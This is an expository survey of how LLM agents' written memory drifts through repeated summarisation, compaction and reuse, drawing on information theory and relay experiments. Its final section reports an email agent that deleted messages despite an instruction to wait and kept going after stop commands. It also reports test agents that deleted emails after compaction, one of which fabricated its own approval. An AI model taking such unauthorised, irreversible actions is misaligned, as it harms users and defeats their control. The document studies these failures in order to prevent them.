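# Semantic, Procedural and Hallucination Drift in the Memory of LLM Agents

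## How an agent's written memory works and what drift means

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and produces more text. An LLM agent is a program that completes a task by repeatedly calling such a model and carrying out the actions it requests, such as running a command, searching the web or editing a file. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the agent has to include in each call everything that should affect the answer. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read in one call, limits how much the agent can include. A long task produces more text than fits in the window, and a new session usually starts with none of the earlier text.

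Developers work around this with a memory store, which is text outside the model's weights (the numbers set by training) that the agent writes, edits and reads back in later steps or sessions. Drift occurs when such a store departs from the truth through ordinary use, with no attacker involved. In semantic drift, the meaning of an entry erodes. In procedural drift, a poor way of working becomes entrenched. In hallucination drift, something the model made up comes to be treated as an established fact.

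Switching the memory off is not an attractive way to avoid drift. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread over several sessions. Agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, compared with roughly 45% for agents that had only a long context window.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on Monday to fix a failing API test. The agent reads some files, runs the test, gets an error, and after a few attempts finds that the test needs Redis, a database, running on the same machine. The raw record of what the agent saw, did and got back is called an episode, or in many papers a trajectory. Before the session ends, the agent writes a note: "The API tests need a local Redis."

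The store already holds older notes about testing. Another model call merges the new note with them, and the merged entry might read "Start Redis before running tests." Consolidation is the process of turning episodes or conversations into lasting entries like this one. On Thursday, the agent starts a new session with a different task. It retrieves the entry, starts Redis, runs the tests, sees them pass, and writes back that the procedure works. The next merge builds on that record. The merged entry is already broader than Monday's note because it omits the restriction to API tests. In this example, the omission adds a few seconds to the task.

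Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works much like this. Each session begins with a fresh context window. As the model works, it saves notes on the user's preferences and corrections, on project decisions, and on where to find outside information. An index file lists the notes, and the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it, whichever comes first, into every new conversation. The model opens the detailed notes when it needs them. When the index gets close to its limit, even if every note is correct, the program prompts the model to shorten it by moving detail into other files, merging entries, and dropping stale ones.

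Products differ in when they merge notes. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, waits until a conversation has been idle for a while and then updates its memory files in the background. According to OpenAI's *Memories* documentation page, users can assign one model to extract notes from each conversation and another to consolidate them.

### What agents store

Some of the stored text is a summary of the session still in progress. Compaction replaces the session's history with this summary so that work can continue. The version described in Anthropic's *Compaction* does this by default at 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The standard prompt instructs the model to write down anything that would be helpful later, including the current state and next steps, and the program then drops everything before the summary. Anthropic's later *Compaction overview* explains that developers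 can keep the most recent turns word for word, and can compact a conversation again if it already starts with a summary and has grown long.

Facts and preferences stay in memory after a session ends. Du gives the example of a user who corrects the date format on three separate days, after which the store holds a single entry with the preferred format and no record of the three corrections. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with "saved memories", which it wrote only during a conversation and mostly when the user explicitly asked. A year later OpenAI added a background process that reads past chats and composes memories from them. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a successor in 2026 that is built on that process.

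Lessons and workflows, finally, are usually called *procedural memory*, which *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) defines as long-term memory dedicated to how to perform tasks. An entry may be a one-line warning about a known pitfall, a workflow (a stored sequence of steps for a type of task), or a piece of code. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saves each routine that has passed a check as a runnable program with a short description. These programs form a skill library, a growing collection of procedures that Voyager reuses and combines.

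*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinctions, using the names working, factual and experiential memory. But content can move between these types. In the system described in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), the useful part of an agent's working notes is summarised and archived when a task ends, then retrieved when a similar task arrives. If an organisation's agents share one memory, they all receive the summary, so a careless sentence in it can become a standing lesson across the organisation.

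### The two processes behind drift

Du puts the cycle into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\; x_t,\; a_t,\; o_t,\; r_t)$$

The first equation gives the agent's action *a* at step *t*, which depends on the current input *x*, the agent's goals *g* and whatever the reading function *R* retrieves from the memory *M*. The second gives the next state of the memory, which an updating function *U* computes from the current memory, the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward signal *r*. Hu and colleagues split *U* into a formation step, which turns raw material into candidate entries, and an evolution step, which merges the candidates into the store. In either notation, the old memory affects the new one both directly and through the action it helped produce.

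Summarisation is the direct path to drift. Each version of the memory is made from the previous one, so a qualifier dropped in one merge is unavailable to the next. Du describes an agent that has 50 user interactions a day. After a week, its 350 turns of history have been through at least three rounds of summary. An instruction from day one never to call the production database directly may survive the first round but vanish by the third, because it came up only once. The example is hypothetical, but according to the survey it mirrors reported problems with deployed chatbots and coding assistants.

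Systems don't have to work this way. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a background job that reads the existing store together with up to 100 past session transcripts and writes a separate new store, leaving the old one unchanged. The merge can therefore use some of the original evidence. If a system instead edits or replaces entries in place and no transcripts survive, the merge can use only the previous version of the memory.

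Memory can also drift indirectly through reuse, because retrieved text shapes the agent's actions, which then supply the material for its next note. In *Agent Drift* (2026), Rath offers this loop as one of three explanations for behaviour that worsens over long interactions. For example, one needlessly wordy reply stored in the shared memory or conversation history can lead to more wordy replies. This can happen without a faulty summary, so even an append-only store, which adds entries and never edits them, is exposed to it.

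Reuse also limits how much an agent can repair its memory by going back to the raw record. If the agent follows a clumsy method from its memory twenty times, its store of episodes will contain twenty accurate records of that method working and none of a better one, because the agent never tried it. Even a perfectly accurate summary of those episodes would lead the agent back to the clumsy method.

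### Where the three kinds come from

The three-part grouping comes from *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, March 2026), a paper from Jinan University. According to its introduction, an agent that rewrites its own memory may distort facts by summarising them repeatedly, reinforce suboptimal workflows, or accept hallucinations (content a model has invented) and malicious injections as valid knowledge.

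The paper's table of failures sorts them differently, under the headings of stability, validity, efficiency and safety. Semantic drift and procedural drift come under stability, along with goal drift, in which accumulated biases in the memory pull the agent's behaviour away from its original instructions. Memory hallucination comes under validity, next to outdated facts. The table describes it as the retrieval of fabricated facts, but in the accompanying text the agent stores hallucinated content as truth. Storage matters for drift because a fabrication that is never stored disappears with the session, while a stored one is repeatedly summarised and reused like every other entry, and can look more credible each time. That is a good reason to follow the introduction and treat memory hallucination as a third kind of drift.

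The paper by Lam and colleagues is conceptual and reports no experiments. It proposes a formula for semantic drift, a theorem about bounding that drift and an architecture for governing memory, and it leaves three hypotheses for others to test. It supplies a vocabulary for semantic, procedural and hallucination drift, but evidence of whether they happen in working systems, and how badly, has to come from other papers.

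*Semantic drift* is the gradual change or loss of meaning in stored content as the system re-encodes it or detaches it from its context. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a user likes mildly spicy food. The system rewrites this as liking spicy food and later as loving very spicy food, and the agent eventually suggests ghost pepper wings.

*Procedural drift* is the gradual worsening of stored lessons, workflows or skills as the agent rewrites and reuses them. Lam and colleagues imagine an agent that learns a convoluted workaround for a simple API call and makes it permanent in memory, which blocks later improvement. Similarly, an office agent that once found the export button broken and copied a report out page by page might keep doing so every month.

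*Hallucination drift* is the process by which invented or unverified content enters the store, loses its uncertain status and is then treated as knowledge. For example, an agent planning a trip guesses that a hotel accepts dogs and puts the guess in its notes. The next consolidation lists the hotel as dog-friendly. The agent later relies on that entry and books the hotel for a family with a dog without checking the policy.

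An entry can show more than one kind of drift, because each kind is defined by what goes wrong with the entry. For example, a merge that deletes the word "probably" from a note changes the note's meaning and presents a guess as a fact, so it is both semantic and hallucination drift.

### Failures that resemble drift

A stale fact was once true but no longer is. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, flies home, and later asks for take-out, only to get a list of places in Singapore. The entry stayed the same while the user's location changed. *GLOVE* (2026) creates such cases deliberately. In a simulated web shop, the phrase "warm color" first means yellow and later means red, but the instructions and screen stay the same, so the agent can discover the change only from its reward. In semantic drift, the entry changes while its subject stays the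 same, and in hallucination drift, the entry was never true. Staleness is harder to separate from drift in procedures. Lam and colleagues list the reinforcement of outdated workflows as procedural drift in their table, so the broken export button above would count as both.

Memory poisoning differs from drift in its origin, because an attacker plants malicious instructions or false claims in what the agent reads and stores. The later effects may look the same, since summarisation and reuse carry planted entries forward as readily as mistaken ones. The two still need different defences, because a filter that looks for hostile text is not designed to catch the agent's own mistakes.

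Catastrophic forgetting is an older problem, in which a model loses its ability on earlier tasks when further training on new ones changes its weights. An agent with a written memory can deteriorate without any change to its weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) discuss this contrast in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* because the decline they observed looks similar from outside. However, it occurred with a fixed set of tasks, and the memory became distorted rather than simply losing old knowledge. It merged unlike types of task and contained over-general rules and incorrect procedures stated with confidence. The usual remedies for catastrophic forgetting, such as rehearsing old examples during training, therefore do not carry over directly.

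A model can also use a long input poorly even when everything in it is correct. Models recall information from the middle of a long text less reliably than from its beginning or end, a problem Du distinguishes from the losses caused by summarisation. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) studies a related failure, in which the agent acts on an old or incomplete version of a fact although the current version is in its context. The paper calls this state drift, but it can occur without any stored entry deteriorating. It is hard to distinguish from similar failures. On one benchmark, two passes by the paper's language-model judge agreed at a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. A judge from a different model family agreed at only 0.37.

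Papers use "semantic drift" for changes in either the meaning of stored text or the agent's aim, so readers have to check which is meant. *Mimosa Framework* (2026), which concerns agents for scientific research, uses the term for an agent's gradual departure from its initial objective as its context fills up. Lam and colleagues would class this as closer to goal drift.

Not every change to an entry is drift. ChatGPT's newer memory is meant to update a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went there in July 2026, once the trip is over. Both versions are correct when written. Lam and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that separating drift from legitimate updates, such as a user's change of address, remains an open problem. A system that rejected everything that contradicted its memory would never replace the old address. Checking an entry for drift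 therefore requires comparing it with what the evidence supported at the time, rather than with its earlier wording. This requires a record of the evidence that no merge has rewritten.

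## Why repeated rewriting loses information

Agents often store a full transcript of their work, but most do not go back to it. After a compaction, Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and several other coding agents continue from the summary alone, so the next compaction summarises text that already contains the previous summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) attributes this to expense and delay. For a session with 800,000 tokens of history, writing a fresh 100,000-token summary from the full transcript would cost $13 at Claude Fable 5's July 2026 prices and take about 26 minutes, which few users would accept before every answer.

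### What a chain of summaries cannot recover

A memory maintained in this way forms a chain, in which each version depends only on the last version and on whatever is new. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ConCise*, write the chain as

$$\sigma_t = f(\sigma_{t-1},\, D_t)$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the summary after round $t$, $D_t$ is the new material that arrives in that round, and $f$ is the model call that combines them. Their programs answer questions by searching for documents over several rounds, but the equation fits an agent that merges notes just as well.

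In the Redis example, a note about browser tests, or about all tests, could have produced the same merged entry as the note about API tests. A model that reads only this entry cannot tell which of the three notes it came from, however capable the model is.

Information theory has a general form of this argument, called the data-processing inequality. Let $Z_k$ stand for the facts that the program established in round $k$. Then

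$$I(Z_k;\, \sigma_{n+1} \mid q) \;\le\; I(Z_k;\, \sigma_n \mid q) \qquad \text{for every round } n \ge k$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much the summary reduces a reader's uncertainty about the facts, and $q$ is the user's question. Each further rewrite either leaves $I$ unchanged or lowers it, so a later rewrite cannot recover information that an earlier one lost. Yan and colleagues conclude that early facts decay as the chain gets longer, but the inequality does not guarantee this, because a rewrite that copies a fact word for word preserves it.

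A model can appear to recover lost information by guessing. If a merge drops the port number that Redis listens on, the next model may fill in the usual one, and it will often be right. But it would have written the same number if the original note had given an unusual port. The guess comes from what the model learned in training and adds no evidence about this machine.

As Yan and colleagues state, the inequality depends on the assumption that later rounds do not retrieve the same facts again. An agent that can reread files or raw records is not limited to what earlier rewrites kept. If the agent in the Redis example opens the test configuration and sees which tests connect to the database, it recovers the lost restriction as new input. This works well for facts about code, which stay in the repository, but an instruction that a user typed once exists only in the transcript. The agent also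 needs a reason to look, and an entry that has lost a qualifier usually looks complete.

Yan and colleagues avoid repeated rewriting by never merging conclusions. Their program adds one short conclusion per round and keeps all earlier ones word for word. The model can still leave out a fact when it first writes a conclusion, and the record grows with every round. Their tests ran for at most four rounds, which is very short compared with the life of an agent's memory.

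### Writing the summary before the question is known

A single rewrite can lose a detail that a later task needs, because the model writes the summary before it receives the task. Tirmazi and colleagues compare compaction to a problem with two people. Alice has the full history and sends Bob one message. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate below a chosen level. Mathematicians have worked out this length for many types of question.

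Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient summary is the same length as the shortest solution to Alice and Bob's problem. A compaction method consists of one procedure that turns the history into a summary and another that turns the summary and a question into an answer. Alice and Bob need the same two procedures. Any compaction method therefore solves their problem with the same length and error rate, and any solution to their problem is a compaction method, so the two minimum lengths are equal. The result assumes that whoever picks the question has not seen the summary.

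If the minimum summary length for some type of question is longer than the summary, no model can reliably answer all such questions from that summary. Meeting the minimum does not guarantee reliable answers, because the theorem covers only information, not computation. An adequate encoding may exist that no language model could write or read.

For some questions, the summary must grow in proportion to the original record. Suppose an agent scans a repository and records the repository's dependencies, and the user may later ask whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. Since that list could contain any package, the summary has to identify every dependency. Compaction can therefore shorten the record by at most a constant factor.

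Free rewriting can take less space than keeping selected passages word for word. Tirmazi and colleagues construct a case where the task is to record which of *n* known items occurred. A newly written code can use one yes-or-no bit per item, whereas selection must keep each item's full name, which takes log₂ *n* bits. With 1,024 possible items, selection needs ten times the space. A developer who bans rewriting in order to protect the facts may therefore fit fewer of them into the context window.

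Tirmazi and colleagues also measured how close a commercial product comes to using the minimum space. They chose questions of set membership, which ask whether a given item was on a recorded list, because a nearly optimal method for these, the Bloom filter, has existed since 1970. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To record an item, a program runs it through several fixed formulas, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets those positions to 1. To check an item, the program looks at the positions the formulas pick for it. If any of them is 0, the item was never recorded. If all are 1, it probably was, though other items may have set those bits. The filter cannot reproduce the list, but it answers membership questions in about 1.44 times the minimum space.

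The experiment put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens of text, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and ran Anthropic's compaction service on them. According to the compaction prompt, the summary would be used only to answer questions about whether an address was on the list. In each of three runs, the model then answered 200 of these questions, half of them about addresses on the list. The error rates were 0.505, 0.535 and 0.555, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. With the whole list left in context, the error rate was 0.02, so the compaction had caused the failure.

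A Bloom filter the same size as the summaries would also have done poorly, giving wrong answers about a third of the time, because the summaries were only around 14 kilobits, or 1,800 characters. They described the kinds of addresses in the list, such as fake PayPal pages, malware addresses and sites about hockey in Montreal. By the standard formula, a filter that wrongly accepts only 1% of unrecorded addresses would need roughly ten times as much space, which is still only about 2% of the original text. But a language model does not naturally write a row of bits, and it is unclear whether one could reliably read it.

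A list of arbitrary strings is hard to summarize. Most of what an agent needs to remember has more structure, and developers can often predict which parts will matter. Tirmazi and colleagues present the result as a snapshot of one service, model and workload. Still, it illustrates a common weakness of summaries: a good description of a collection may contain almost nothing about its individual members.

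The theorem covers one compaction. Any later compaction that works from the summary can lose more information but cannot recover any, so questions that cannot be answered after the first compaction remain unanswerable. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how quickly the error grows with further compactions. OpenAI's Codex warns users that multiple compactions can make the model less accurate, and other researchers have measured how many rules remain after repeated compaction.

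### How quickly items disappear

The simplest model of the growth in losses assumes that each rewrite keeps any given item with probability *r*, regardless of what happened before. The item then survives *n* rewrites with probability

$$r^n$$

This is also the expected retention, the share of chosen items still present. If *r* is 0.9, about 35% of items remain after ten rewrites.

| Kept per rewrite | After 5 rewrites | After 10 | After 20 |
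|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Testing only one summary can therefore be misleading. A summariser that keeps 95% of the important facts each time will do well on that test, but after 20 rounds it will have lost nearly two thirds of them.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran an experiment that can be used to check the formula. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 items in it, including names, dates, percentages, quotations and hedges. They gave the article to Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Each later call received only the previous call's message and the same instruction. They ran 100 of these chains, each 100 steps long.

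On average 8.8 of the 26 items survived, or 34%. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number levelled off at around nine. No single value of *r* produces that curve. Falling from 26 items to nine in 20 steps requires an *r* of about 0.95, which would leave an average of 0.1 items after 100 steps.

The curve makes sense if some items survive more easily than others. If nine items always survived a rewrite and the other 17 each survived with probability 0.8, about 11 would remain after ten steps and nine after 20, with almost no change after that. The experiment supports this explanation, because the names of people and places mostly persisted while figures, quotations and hedges disappeared early. Shrinking text may also have contributed, since there is little reason to cut anything from a message that is already short.

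This second explanation matters for agents because their memories keep receiving new material. The nine items that survived the relay did not have to compete with new material, but in a memory store with a size limit, every new note competes with the old ones for space. An agent's memory might therefore go on losing items instead of levelling off as the relay did. A fact that comes up in every session has many chances to be saved again, so the items most at risk are those that appeared once and seldom come up, such as the instruction about the production database in Du's example.

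Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested whether the final message contained more information than it appeared to. When they asked the model to present the message to a human reader, the average number of items rose by only 0.1, as one would expect from the data-processing inequality.

### Distorted text and stable text

The decay formula treats each item as present or absent, but a rewrite can also replace an item with something false. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports examples of both outcomes from an experiment in which models translated English texts into another language and back 100 times. One article said that European football's governing body had fined two national associations after crowds booed the anthems before a match. The experiment used several temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. At a temperature of 1,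 the final version no longer mentioned the booing, only unspecified "incidents" before the match. At 0.75, the article said that the anthems themselves were deemed offensive.

For an agent, the distorted version is usually more dangerous than the vague one. Someone who reads about "incidents" can see that the text is vague and look for the original report. The claim about offensive anthems is as specific as the truth, so a reader has no reason to check it.

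Distortions can also build on each other. In another article, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten round trips through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock came loose from it. After 100 round trips, a small car received $50,000 in compensation because a rock hit it. Each translation was based only on the previous version, including its mistakes.

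A chain may also stop changing after it has lost information, and this stability is easy to mistake for accuracy. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked models to rephrase single sentences repeatedly. When the models always chose the most probable next word, most chains soon settled on one sentence or a short cycle. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start" and kept the meaning. Llama-3.1-8B alternated between a story that commences with a prologue and a narrative that begins with one. It dropped "we" in the first step and never recovered it, although the chain was stable from then on.

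With some randomness in its choice of words, GPT-4o-mini rephrased 450 sentences 500 times each, and in more than two thirds of these chains it was still producing new sentences in the last 50 rounds. Geng and colleagues counted any difference in wording as a new sentence, so this figure does not show that the meaning kept changing. A memory entry may be accurate or wrong regardless of how often its wording changes.

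There is a mathematical reason to expect chains to forget where they started. Geng and colleagues apply a second form of the data-processing inequality:

$$D(XP \,\|\, YP) \;\le\; D(X \,\|\, Y)$$

Applying the same rewriting step to two probability distributions over sentences never makes them easier to tell apart. If a memory store begins with two contrasting notes, repeated rewriting can make them more alike but cannot bring back a lost contrast.

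In models of *iterated learning*, which come from research on human learning, each learner sees only what the previous learner produced. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), these models predict that the information passed along drifts towards what the learners already expected and away from the evidence. For an agent rewriting its memory, this would mean that unusual facts are particularly at risk of being lost. If a project runs its tests in a strange order, the agent's note may end up describing the normal order, and the note would survive later rewrites because it looks right. Ghafouri and Ferrara saw a similar effect in tone, where texts that began with very different levels of certainty and emotion converged on moderate confidence and muted feeling.

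### What the telephone experiments measured

Mohamed and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of this kind of distortion. They took 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news) and translated each text from English into another language and back 100 times. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They scored accuracy with FActScore, which splits a text into small claims and checks each one. In this study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the claims against the original document.

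Accuracy fell much faster with Thai than with French. For news articles translated by Llama, the average slope of the accuracy score was −0.004 with French and −0.018 with Thai. For Mistral, the slopes were −0.007 and −0.038. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. The slopes are useful for comparing languages, but they cannot be the loss per round over the whole experiment, because a score between 0 and 1 cannot fall by 0.038 a hundred times.

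Longer chains did much worse. When each round translated the text through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, with one of the two models chosen at random for each step, accuracy fell to 0.054 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. Ten of these rounds contain 50 translations, and almost all the accuracy had been lost by then.

The rephrasing test is closer to what agents do, since they don't normally translate their notes. Mohamed and colleagues asked models to rephrase 30 news articles while preserving all the meaning. Accuracy still declined, and after 100 rounds it had not clearly levelled off. Chains that mixed several models lost more than chains with one model. This is relevant to products that use one model to extract notes and another to consolidate them, although the experiment did not test that arrangement.

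In the translation chains, a lower temperature and stricter prompts both reduced the loss of information. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. The stricter prompts told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critical audit of simulated societies of language models, tests the effect of instructions more directly. It repeats an earlier telephone experiment in which the prompt told each agent to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Chains of 15 GPT-3.5 agents relayed 20 texts, five times per text, under three conditions: with that instruction, with no instruction about accuracy, and with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. Similarity to the original text fell significantly faster with no accuracy instruction than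 with one. The chains with no instruction did not differ significantly from those told to be inaccurate (p = 0.079), but a result this close to the usual threshold of 0.05 is weak evidence that the two are the same.

The retention rate *r* therefore depends on the instruction, the temperature and the material as well as the model. A prompt to share the important parts, as in Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay, allows omissions that a prompt to preserve every detail forbids. A compaction prompt has to allow some omissions, because compaction is meant to shorten the text.

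The exact numbers are weak evidence about current agents. Mohamed and colleagues used models with seven to nine billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 is older still, so stronger models may well lose less per step. Relays also leave out the rest of an agent's work. No new notes arrive, and no task fails because of a wrong entry, so nothing prompts a correction. The relays do show that distortion can accumulate from ordinary rewriting alone, even when the prompt asks for the meaning to stay the same. Experiments on stored lessons are designed to separate this effect from other causes of decline.

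### Measuring drift with embeddings

To compare memory systems, researchers would like a single number for how far a memory has moved from the truth. Lam and colleagues propose one based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows and is 1 if they match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The proposed measure of drift is

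$$\delta(M_T, K) = 1 - \cos\big(E(M_T),\, E(K)\big)$$

where $M_T$ is the memory after *T* updates, *K* is an ideal record of the truth and *E* computes the embedding. In practice, an unaltered log of what the agent observed would stand in for *K*.

Lam and colleagues use this measure in a theorem about correction. If each update adds at most ε of error, the total after *T* updates is at most *T* × ε. If the system checks its memory against the unaltered log every *N* updates and repairs the memory, error can build up only between repairs, so it stays on the order of *N* × ε however long the agent runs. With ε at 0.01, the limit after 1,000 updates is 10 without repairs. With a repair every 20 updates, it is 0.2 plus any error the repairs leave behind.

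The argument for periodic repair is sensible, but the theorem supports it less than these numbers suggest. The proof gives only upper limits. A memory that drifted by 0.1 in its first 30 updates and then stopped would also satisfy the limit for a system without repairs. Lam and colleagues list approximately linear drift as a hypothesis for others to test, and do not claim to have observed it. Drift levelled off in Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay, which is a reason to doubt that the hypothesis holds generally.

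This measure of drift has a maximum of 2, so it cannot keep growing linearly. With ε at 0.01, the upper bound of *T* × ε reaches 2 at 200 updates and no longer constrains the drift after that.

Adding up the errors is valid if ε means the increase in distance from the truth at each update. If ε means the distance between consecutive versions, which is easier to measure, the sum can underestimate the total drift. For example, two turns of 45 degrees each count as 0.29 on this scale, but together they make a right angle, which counts as 1. Many small changes in the same direction can therefore produce far more drift than their sum.

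The theorem by Lam and colleagues also assumes that each repair brings the memory back to within a fixed distance of the truth. In a real system, another model call would have to make the repair. It would need to read a log that may be longer than the context window, find the entries that had changed meaning and rewrite them without adding mistakes. The $13 summary gives some idea of the cost of rereading a long history, but experiments would be needed to show whether the result is accurate.

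The most serious problem with embedding similarity is that it may miss the errors that matter. If a merge drops the word "never" from an instruction never to call the production database directly, it reverses the rule. But the two versions share their topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be almost the same. The difference is even smaller if the embedding covers a whole file of notes. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay, similarity to the original article declined only moderately while two thirds of the marked items disappeared. The similarity scores in *The PIMMUR Principles* also come from embeddings and could miss the same kinds of errors.

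Checking specific facts and rules one by one avoids this problem, although someone has to choose them in advance. The check also has to cover what each item means. In the story of the lorry and the slabs, a search for 50,000 would have found the figure both in the original article and after 100 round trips, but by then it had become the compensation paid to a car.

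## What running summaries drop during a long task

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw, had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox it began deleting emails. She sent three messages from her phone telling it to stop, then ran to the computer running it to shut it down.

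Yue said that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction (quoted in Willison, 2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this explanation to her. It plausibly explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after three new messages telling it to stop, so something else probably went wrong.

### How a session's history becomes a summary

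The program that runs an agent counts the tokens in the session and starts a compaction when they reach a set number. Developers can lower Anthropic's default of 150,000 tokens to 50,000. OpenClaw's documentation gives a trigger of 75% of the context window or less, or at most 750,000 tokens for a model with a million-token window. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for testing models, starts a compaction when the window is 90% full.

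The program then asks a model, usually the one doing the task, for a summary. In its default prompt, Anthropic asks for anything that would help continue the task but doesn't mention rules the user has set. Developers can write their own prompt, but it replaces the default completely. One example prompt in the documentation lists code snippets, variable names and technical decisions as things to focus on, but not user instructions.

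OpenClaw has a more careful prompt, which *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints as the Pi prompt. One of its seven fixed headings is for any constraints, preferences or requirements the user mentioned. If OpenClaw used this prompt on Yue's inbox, as Wang and colleagues believe, the model left out something it had been instructed to include.

The summarising model may not receive the whole session either. OpenClaw now gives it at most 160,000 characters, or about 40,000 tokens. Half goes to the newest messages and a quarter to the user's older messages, each cut to 2,000 characters. The rest holds the oldest messages and samples of the messages in between. After a session of 750,000 tokens, the model would write its summary from about 5% of the text.

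Finally, the program replaces the old messages with the summary, and the next compaction works from that summary. The model can then include a rule from the user's opening message in the next summary only if the previous one contained it. OpenClaw keeps every message on disk, but according to its documentation, facts left out of one summary do not return in later ones. OpenClaw can now carry a copy of the user's current request through repeated compactions, which should protect any instructions in that request.

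Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, found that about 90% of failures after compaction in coding and web-browsing agents were omissions. In the rest, the summary added or changed something. One user wanted an agent to remove the calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent did so, which broke the code.

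Rules about how to work are easy to omit from a summary because the agent can continue without them. In Yue's session, the agent would have known what to do next from a summary that described the task as clearing out old email. Her instruction to wait affected only whether the agent was allowed to do it.

### One compaction

Wang and colleagues built a test modelled on Yue's case. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and a tool that deleted messages without asking for confirmation. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. Whenever the agent paused, a script replied with a phrase such as "Keep going" that did not approve any deletion. The program compacted the session once, at 100,000 tokens, using the Pi prompt.

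Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of them. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived (8%).

Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The agent started from the same summaries and mailbox in both versions, so the difference is good evidence that the missing instruction caused many of the deletions. However, repeating the instruction did not always prevent them. In one of the 13 sessions, the agent wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

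The sample is smaller than 100 sessions suggests, because Wang and colleagues produced them from only 20 summaries, continuing each with five different phrases. Five of those summaries kept the instruction and 15 lost it. Comparing behaviour before and after compaction is also less reliable than comparing the two versions after it, because the agent was further into the task by then.

To measure the loss more broadly, Wang and colleagues built the test suite CONPACT. They wrote 15 *side constraints*, which are instructions about how to do a task that still apply in later messages. Three restrict the agent's actions, for example by forbidding it to send email on the user's behalf. The others concern what information it may use or reveal, how it should work, which of several valid options it should prefer, and the form of its answers. The researchers inserted each constraint into 50 ordinary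 chats, 50 sessions in which an agent used tools, and 50 long research sessions, which gave 750 combinations for each kind of history. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long.

After compaction, one model judged whether the summary still contained the constraint. Another then answered a question with two options, one of which broke the constraint. The judge agreed with a human annotator on all 50 summaries in a blind check.

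The methods kept 17% of constraints on average. Two of them do not use a language model to write a summary. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes words that a small classifier labels unimportant. Both kept almost no constraints. The other methods kept about 23% on average, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini with the Pi prompt kept 98% of constraints in research sessions and 6.7% in chats.

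The chats were an unusually hard case. Wang and colleagues made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, and by default they put the constraint in the first message. A model summarising such a chat might reasonably conclude that an instruction from the first conversation no longer applied.

Retention depended heavily on the length of the history, reaching about 90% with 10,000 tokens of tool use and falling as the history grew to 100,000. The summaries stayed nearly the same length, typically a few hundred tokens, so a longer history left less room for each part of it. Compacting earlier might therefore improve a given summary, but it would also require more compactions in the same session.

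Retention also depended on where a constraint appeared. In the tool-use sessions, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle of the history and 80% from the most recent message. Users tend to put their ground rules at the start of a session, where retention was lowest. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the distance between the constraint and the request for a summary, which comes at the end. When they halved the history, retention rose by 23 points for constraints at the start and by only one point for those at the end, as their explanation predicts.

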